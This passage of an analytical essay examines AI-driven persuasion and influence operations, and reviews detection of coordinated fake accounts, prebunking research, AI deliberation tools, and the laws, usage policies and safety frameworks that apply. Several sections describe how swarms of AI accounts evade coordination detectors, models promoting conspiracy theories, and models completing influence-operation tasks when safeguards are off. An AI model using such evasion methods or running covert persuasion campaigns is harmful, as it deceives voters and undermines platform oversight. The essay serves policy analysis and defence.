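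Scientific American also reported that hospitalisations and deaths rose whenever these gists grew stronger. The health analysis did not include deaths, and its significant results for hospitals went in the opposite direction, from admissions to posts about lockdowns. The researchers compared five topics with five health measures in both directions, making 50 tests at each delay of up to 14 days. Chance alone would make two or three of the 50 tests at any one delay pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

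The study therefore found correlations with a time order in a period that had already ended. A real test would forecast vaccinations for weeks or places that the researchers had held back, and compare those forecasts with ones based only on recent vaccinations. Google's flu tracker, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, shows why the comparison matters. David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Official figures three weeks old gave a better estimate.

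Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) took an approach closer to what a health agency needs. They ran experiments to measure how vaccine headlines changed people's willingness to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effects of about 13,000 links shared on Facebook in early 2021. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered willingness by 0.05 percentage points per American user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper's report that a healthy doctor had died after a vaccination.

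These estimates are based on the assumption that a headline has the same effect on Facebook as in a survey, which probably makes them too high. The ratio between them depends less on this assumption. A warning system that flagged only falsehoods would have missed most of the estimated harm, but widening it to every worrying story would have flagged accurate journalism too.

### Teaching people to spot manipulation

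Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Its supporters compare it to vaccination, because people see a weakened example of the trick along with an explanation of how it works. A short video might show how an advertisement uses fear, or how a speaker offers only two choices when there are more.

Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested such videos in the laboratory and then as advertisements on YouTube. In the YouTube trial, 22,632 users answered one question about a manipulative headline. Those who had seen a video, usually within the previous day, identified the technique about 5 percentage points more often than those who had not. A later trial on Instagram by Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2025) found a difference of 21 points, which was still detectable after five months. However, only about 800 of the 375,000 people who had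 seen the video answered the quiz.

The protection usually fades over time. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with more than 11,000 people and found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. Reminders made the protection last longer.

It is less clear that people become better judges of news. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of prebunking games and found that players mainly became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 headlines a person sees are false, and a game makes her reject an extra 5 per cent of both kinds. For every 400 headlines, she will reject one more false headline and 19 more true ones. Training that teaches people to tell true headlines from false ones would avoid this, so trials need to include both.

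Recognising a trick in a quiz may also do little to weaken its effect. Fabio Carrella and colleagues (2025) warned people that a political advertisement was targeted at their personality, but the matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones.

Language models can help by writing prebunks while a rumour is only hours old. Mitchell Linegar and colleagues (2024) used a model to help write short articles about common election rumours, and tested them on about 4,300 American voters. The articles reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week. That might be long enough just before an election, but officials would need to choose the rumours carefully, because prebunking the wrong one may introduce it to people who would never have heard it.

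### Looking for coordination

The 40 artificial accounts on the town's forum could each write a reasonable post about the wind farm, so a moderator who judged posts one at a time would find nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for agreement too close to be a coincidence. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* lists their other proposals, including simulated attacks to test platforms' defences, ways for people to verify themselves without losing privacy, and a shared "AI Influence Observatory". The article does not report tests of these proposals.

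Two accounts can repeatedly raise the same subject at the same time without coordinating. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 20 chance of raising the same subject within the same ten minutes. The chance that they do so five times running is about 1 in 3.2 million, but a platform with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, so roughly 1,600 pairs would do it by luck. The calculation also assumes that people post independently, but a televised debate or a broken turbine can prompt many people to post about it at once.

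The method has worked on a known operation. In 2012 South Korea's National Intelligence Service secretly used Twitter accounts to support the governing party's presidential candidate, and court records later identified many of them. Franziska Keller and colleagues (2020) showed that such accounts could be detected because they posted identical messages at almost the same time. With AI, operators can word every post differently. They can also vary the timing, but accounts that join in gradually over months are less likely to look like a sudden majority. The need to avoid detection can therefore limit an operation even if it is never exposed.

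The greater difficulty is that real movements far outnumber covert operations. Residents who oppose the wind farm may share a template letter, arrange to post on the same evening and open accounts just to do so. Churches, unions and fan clubs do similar things. Suppose a platform examines 10,000 groups of accounts that have suddenly begun to agree, and ten of those groups are covert operations.

| Detector | Operations caught | Operations missed | Real movements flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
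|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of real groups | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 3 | 7 | 1 | 75% |

The first detector classifies 99 per cent of all groups correctly, but 92 per cent of its flags are false. The third rarely flags a group wrongly but misses most operations. Better models can reduce both false flags and missed operations, but an operator with a better model can increase them again.

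A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, which requires new evidence, such as payments or login records. Investigators who looked again at the same posts would probably mistake the same real movements for operations. If a check using new evidence also caught 90 per cent of operations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real groups, applying it to the first detector's 109 flags would leave about eight operations and one real movement. A platform can also match its response to how confident it is, for example by leaving suspect accounts online but not counting them when it decides which subjects are popular.

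Another defence, proof of personhood, limits how many accounts one operator can have. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that her credential is valid without revealing which one it is. She has one pseudonym per site, so each site can limit her to one account, and because the pseudonyms differ, sites cannot combine their records to track her.

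The opponent would then need to borrow or buy credentials from 40 people to put 40 accounts on the town's forum. That is harder than creating accounts, though a rich operator could still do it. The credential also shows only that an account is linked to a real person, who may let a model write every post. If every site required a credential, people without identity documents could be unable to post, and a government that controlled the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. Several independent issuers would reduce that risk but make it easier for one person to get more than one credential.

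An operation may put ten accounts on each of ten platforms, so that no single platform sees anything unusual. A shared observatory could reveal all 100 accounts by pooling evidence across platforms. Outside researchers have less evidence to pool because Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024.

Simulated attacks on platforms would be cheap and put no real users at risk. But simulated societies tend to agree much faster than people do. A detector trained on them might classify rapid agreement as normal and miss a real swarm, so its designers would also need records of real movements.

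### Helping people see one another accurately

Models can also help a society find out what its members think and what they could accept. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts several statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended less divided than they had begun. The revised statements gave extra weight to minority objections. In all, 5,734 people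 took part.

Like a model that ranks leaflets, the second model predicts how people will respond to different wordings, but here members see the result, can object to it and vote on it. Even so, whoever runs the system could favour drafts that lean one way, and members might not notice because they never see the rejected ones. A statement can also win by being vague. If the same system mediated thousands of groups, their conclusions might share its slant, so their agreement would mean less than it seemed to.

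Soham De, Bakker and colleagues later used a similar approach for Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts. One model combines competing notes into many new versions, and a second model, trained on past ratings, picks the version most likely to satisfy people who usually disagree. Participants preferred these notes to the best existing ones about three times out of four.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, went further and had models predict preferences that citizens had not expressed. They used policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices better than the assumption that people always side with the candidate closest to their politics. Such predictions could help a council decide which of 100 proposals to put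 to residents, but they are no substitute for a vote. Organisers might also rehearse a debate with simulated citizens. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking how much the members of a simulated group disagree, as well as what they decide.

False beliefs about opponents are easier to correct. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. This approach is appealing partly because people dislike such conversations less when the partner is a machine. Participants would accept nearly ten minutes of reflecting on their own death to avoid three minutes with a real opponent, compared with five minutes to avoid the chatbot.

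In one study, 500 people each talked to the chatbot for ten minutes about the environment. Beforehand, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but in fact the average Republican mildly favoured them. Afterwards, participants' estimates of their opponents' views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party had risen by 4.3 points out of 100. This study had no control group, but a later study with one found a larger effect on Democrats' warmth. In another study, 67 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot about immigration chose a real conversation with an opponent over reflecting on death, compared with 61 per cent of a control group. Most of the added warmth had faded within a week.

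The chatbot was itself inaccurate. On the same five-point scale, real Republicans averaged 3.7 but the chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.1, and real Democrats averaged 4.1 but the chatbot playing a Democrat scored 4.6. It helped Democrats because their beliefs about Republicans were even less accurate. Someone who already had an accurate view of the other party could learn a stereotype from it.

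Real survey figures avoid this problem, and they produced the largest fall in support for undemocratic practices in the test by Voelkel and colleagues. A chatbot could use those figures instead of inventing a typical opponent. People also care what their own side thinks of them, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce hostility must account for those perceived norms.

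### Does attack or defence gain more?

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Costello and colleagues (2026) later had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated the version that promoted conspiracies more favourably.

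The later study also found two advantages for defenders. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies. A company can impose that rule on its own chatbot, but not on an open model that someone else runs. The corrective conversation also has to reach the people who were misled, and they may not want to have it.

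Better models probably help attackers more than defenders where success depends on text. They make artificial accounts harder to spot, and failed messages harm an attacker less than a health agency, which loses trust when one backfires. Attackers also benefit because effects fade over time. They can act in the week before a vote, while protection has to be in place whenever the attack comes.

Defenders have the advantage where success depends on things that models do not make much easier to obtain, such as established accounts, real identities and public trust. They can also recruit 32,000 people openly, measure side effects and share the results, whereas a covert operator who ran a study of that size would risk discovery. Platforms and health agencies would therefore gain more from securing accounts and testing messages on people than from trying to write more than their opponents.

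Research that protects people can also help those who want to harm them. Voelkel and colleagues reported which treatment raised support for violence, and other teams need to know that to avoid repeating the mistake. Researchers could publish the general findings and share details, such as a ranking of the stories that most discourage vaccination, only with people who need them. Outsiders could not check those details, so independent auditors would need full access.

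Governments have a particular reason to present manipulation as protection. South Korea's intelligence service described its online campaign as psychological warfare against North Korea, but the campaign targeted South Korean voters. In 2017 a court sentenced the service's former director to four years in prison. A government today could describe the same kind of campaign as building resilience, and it could use a model of its citizens' weak points either to protect them or to manipulate them.

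One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the campaign would still work if the public knew how it was run. A health agency's video about scare tactics will still work if the agency announces it, names the groups it wants to reach and publishes the results. But if a ministry posts as hundreds of ordinary citizens, disclosure would ruin the campaign even if every post is true, because readers would learn that the citizens did not exist.

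## Which laws and company policies apply?

Most relevant laws depend on whose data someone used, what a message contains, how it reached people or who paid for it. A model of a whole population can fall outside all of these laws. Few laws depend on whether a campaign would still work if the public knew how it was run.

Suppose a firm builds 10,000 personas from a country's census tables and past election results, and has a commercial language model answer as each one. It tests 100 messages on them and sells a client the one that most widens the gap between the country's two main political camps. The message is true, none of the personas describes a real person, and the firm never contacts a voter.

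Data protection law barely restricts this firm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, not anonymous statistics. If the firm built digital twins from interviews with real voters, it would be handling political opinions, which the regulation specially protects, and it would usually need each person's explicit consent. But it has little reason to go to that trouble, since GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well from descriptions of hypothetical Americans, which the regulation doesn't cover.

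### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans mention groups as well as individuals, so studying a population does not by itself exempt the firm. But the bans probably don't apply to the firm, because its model doesn't use any technique on anyone, and because a true message, openly argued, does not obviously impair a voter's judgement.

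The Act also covers high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These include AI intended to influence an election or how people vote. However, the Act exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics. The firm would argue that only its client sees the ranking. A regulator could reply that voters see the winning message, which would be a stronger argument if the model had written the message as well as ranked it.

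Nobody will settle the point soon, because the EU has delayed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. For systems meant to influence elections, the date is 2 December 2027. The regulation keeps the existing bans and adds two more, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect the firm.

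One part of the EU's rules does address whole populations, but it applies to the developers of language models. Those with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out how they can comply. Every signatory must examine four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This is broad enough to include help with choosing a divisive message, but the definition emphasises persuasion in conversation and personalised targeting, and a developer could satisfy the Code by testing only those.

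The Digital Services Act regulates the platforms and search engines where the message might spread. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how they affect civic discourse and elections, and act on the risks they find. In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under these rules over its handling of Romania's presidential election. The firm behind the message has no such duty because it runs no platform. A platform might notice a burst of fake accounts repeating the message, but it could not tell that a simulation had chosen it.

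The regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closest to covering the firm itself. It counts preparing a message, as well as publishing it, as political advertising. A business that prepares a message for a party, or one designed to influence a vote or a law, may therefore have to keep records of who paid, how much and for which campaign. In the three months before an election, such businesses must not serve sponsors from outside the EU, with some exceptions for residents. The firm could try to avoid these rules by selling a forecast and letting the client write the message. The rules would not apply if the client wanted to set two religious groups against each other without trying to influence a vote or law.

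Under the same regulation, anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the person concerned, with explicit consent for that purpose, and may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinion. These rules would prevent much of what Cambridge Analytica claimed to do, but they don't cover a message that goes to everybody. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, which makes paid campaigns harder but doesn't stop a client from handing out leaflets or posting from ordinary accounts.

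### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI and persuasion. Federal election law requires many paid advertisements to name their sponsor and bars foreign nationals from spending money on elections. Many states restrict deceptive deepfakes of candidates. None of these rules covers testing messages on simulated voters, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech would make it hard to write one that does.

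The closest precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records that drug companies used to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech and that a state may not burden speech because it persuades too well. The firm's forecasts contain less sensitive information than those records, so courts would probably also strike down a ban on selling them for political persuasion.

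The client has even stronger legal protection. American courts allow people to publish divisive political arguments, often anonymously, and the Supreme Court has held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Legislators can still punish fraud, defamation and incitement to imminent violence, require sponsors of election advertising to identify themselves, and keep foreign money out of elections. If the client were a foreign government, a firm advising it on American politics would probably have to register as its agent, but registering would not stop the sale.

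### Britain and the foreign client

In Britain, too, a firm's liability depends largely on who its client is. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, which requires a link to a foreign power, an intention to produce an effect such as manipulating how people take part in politics, and conduct that is criminal, coercive or misleading. Selling an accurate forecast does not by itself meet the conduct requirement. But the Act also makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in activities in the UK, and that offence covers conduct of any kind. If the firm knew, or should reasonably have known, that such a service would use its work, it could be guilty even if it had used no personal data and written nothing false.

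If the same firm had sold the same message to a British party, it would probably have done nothing illegal. Intelligence services also buy through intermediaries, so a firm that asks few questions about its clients may never learn whom it is helping.

Existing law applies more readily to what the client does next.

| What the client does with the message | Rule that could apply |
|---|---|
| Has a chatbot argue for it while posing as a person | The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and California forbids using a disguised bot to influence a vote |
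| Has an AI-generated voice read it to Americans by telephone | Federal rules on automated calls generally require prior consent |
| Pays for online political advertisements in Britain without naming itself | British election law requires them to show who is behind them |
| Posts it from hundreds of fake accounts for a foreign power | Britain's foreign interference offence, because the accounts mislead |

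### What AI companies allow

The firm must also follow its language model supplier's terms, which go further than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and any use that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "campaigning" as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, analyse trends and suggest slogans or themes for a person to deliver, but not to work out which voter or audience should receive which message, even if a human reviews the result.

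The firm's work falls on both sides of that line. If its report ranks the messages by their effect on the whole country, it looks like trend analysis. If the report adds that one message works best on tenants and another on homeowners, it breaks the rule on audiences. But a message divides a country because groups respond to it differently, so the firm has to compare groups to find the most divisive one. OpenAI could also invoke its ban on manipulation, but it would need to know what the client intended.

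Anthropic has moved towards narrower rules. Its June 2024 policy banned campaigning altogether. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found this an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing, and that it would instead prohibit deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. The current *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, no longer has a clause on targeting voters. Users may not run fake accounts to mislead people about "how widely a view is held", hide who sponsors a message meant to influence the public, or build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns. These rules cover most ways of creating a synthetic consensus. But the policy's section on surveillance allows aggregated analysis that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose, so the firm could probably use Claude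 as long as its client planned to campaign openly.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes. Since the firm's message is true, this rule would not stop it either.

These rules share two weaknesses. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has not agreed to any of them, and the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed was already using such models to profile its targets. The companies can also make exceptions. OpenAI may exempt approved partners case by case, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Governments have some of the strongest reasons to want a model of their own population, and the public may not learn what such a contract permits.

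### What AI companies test for

Besides usage policies, which govern customers, AI companies have safety frameworks that govern their own conduct. These frameworks state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a test version from 2023, tracked four risks, including persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

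In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of risks it only researches. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The evidence partly supports OpenAI, since campaigns could test messages before language models existed, and most measured effects are small and fade. But persuasion is at least as measurable as the risks OpenAI kept, and an election result is hard to reverse once the winner takes office. Three months after releasing the framework, OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must still assess harmful manipulation.

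By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets what it calls an exploratory threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, "over the course of interactions with the model", and so add to the risk of severe harm. The framework recommends only moderate security for such a model because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI takes a similar view of slow harms, but it stopped tracking this risk altogether because it requires tracked risks to be instantaneous or irremediable.

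To measure the ability, Google DeepMind (2026) recruits people and records their attitudes. It randomly assigns them to material without AI, a model told to manipulate them, or a model not explicitly told to do so, then measures what they believe and do. This is a sound test of a persuasive chatbot, but it would not detect the ability to pick the most divisive of 100 leaflets, because the voters who read the leaflet never interact with the model. A model that is unpersuasive in conversation would pass even if it were excellent at forecasting public reactions.

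Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and leaves other harms to the usage policy and to research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic has still tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

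A company's framework is a poor guide to how its models behave. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even though Google was the only one of the three companies with a formal threshold for manipulation. That threshold concerns how well a model persuades, whereas the test measured whether it would try. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The framework also lets Google consider whether rival models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

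### Rules for pollsters

Pollsters have written the most specific rules on simulated people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves the word "participants" for humans and states that researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers must disclose how they generated simulated answers, how many human answers each result is based on, which tasks AI performed and how people checked its work. Readers must be able to tell when a sample mixes humans and simulations.

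These duties apply whether researchers publish their results or give them to a private client. The firm would therefore have to tell its client that it had interviewed nobody, and could not advertise "a survey of 10,000 voters". It would not have to tell the public anything unless it released the results. The code also does not protect the voters who later receive the message. It forbids practices that harm participants, and neither simulated people nor voters who took no part in the research are participants.

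The code binds AAPOR's members, and the association can investigate complaints against them, but a company that simulates electorates does not have to join. Market researchers have a similar system. ESOMAR, their international association, publishes 20 questions for buyers to ask suppliers of AI-based research, such as where the data came from and how the supplier tested its model. These questions can help buyers avoid a bad simulation, but they do less to protect the public from a buyer who wants to use a good one to do harm.

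Gallup and FiftyPlusOne both keep simulated answers out of what they publish. Such policies protect the accuracy of published opinion figures but have no effect on private forecasts. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs good data from people, and the Pew Research Center's test of digital twins supports this conclusion.

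### Proposals to close the gap

A disclosure law could require anyone who sells forecasts of political reactions to record the client, purpose and method, and to show the records to a regulator on request. The EU's regulation on political advertising already imposes similar duties on those who prepare messages, so extending it to those who only rank them would be a modest change. Covert firms might not comply, but because the law would require them to identify their clients, they could no longer plead ignorance if one turned out to be a foreign intelligence service. In the United States the law would face a First Amendment challenge, and pollsters might join it, since they also study political reactions for private clients. AAPOR (2026) filed a court brief in April defending First Amendment rights and opinion research. The regulator would also have to keep the rankings confidential to prevent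 others from using them.

AI companies could instead control access, for example by verifying the identity of customers who simulate large electorates. If each of the firm's 10,000 personas reads all 100 messages, the firm sends a million requests, which an AI company would notice. But the firm could send only 100 requests by asking the model directly how each message would change opinion, as Vivalt did with economic experiments. Monitoring by volume would then flag academics who simulate people one at a time and miss the campaign, while monitoring by content would flag health agencies as well as the campaign. The more trouble a company causes its customers, the more of them will switch to open models, which nobody monitors.

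Capability tests could fill the gap in the existing frameworks. A developer would have its model rank messages from megastudies whose results were not yet public by their effects, including effects on hostility between groups. The developer would then compare the ranking with the eventual results and with the guesses of campaign professionals. Researchers already run these studies, so the extra cost would be small. The European Commission has grounds to ask signatories of the Code of Practice for such a test, since the Code already names the targeting of large populations as a risk.

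It is hard to decide what score should count as dangerous, since even weak predictions could help a campaign win a very close election. A developer could object that the same score measures how useful its model is to a health agency, and that publishing it would help manipulators choose which model to buy. Developers could give the scores only to regulators and outside evaluators, but then the public would have to trust that somebody had acted on a bad result.
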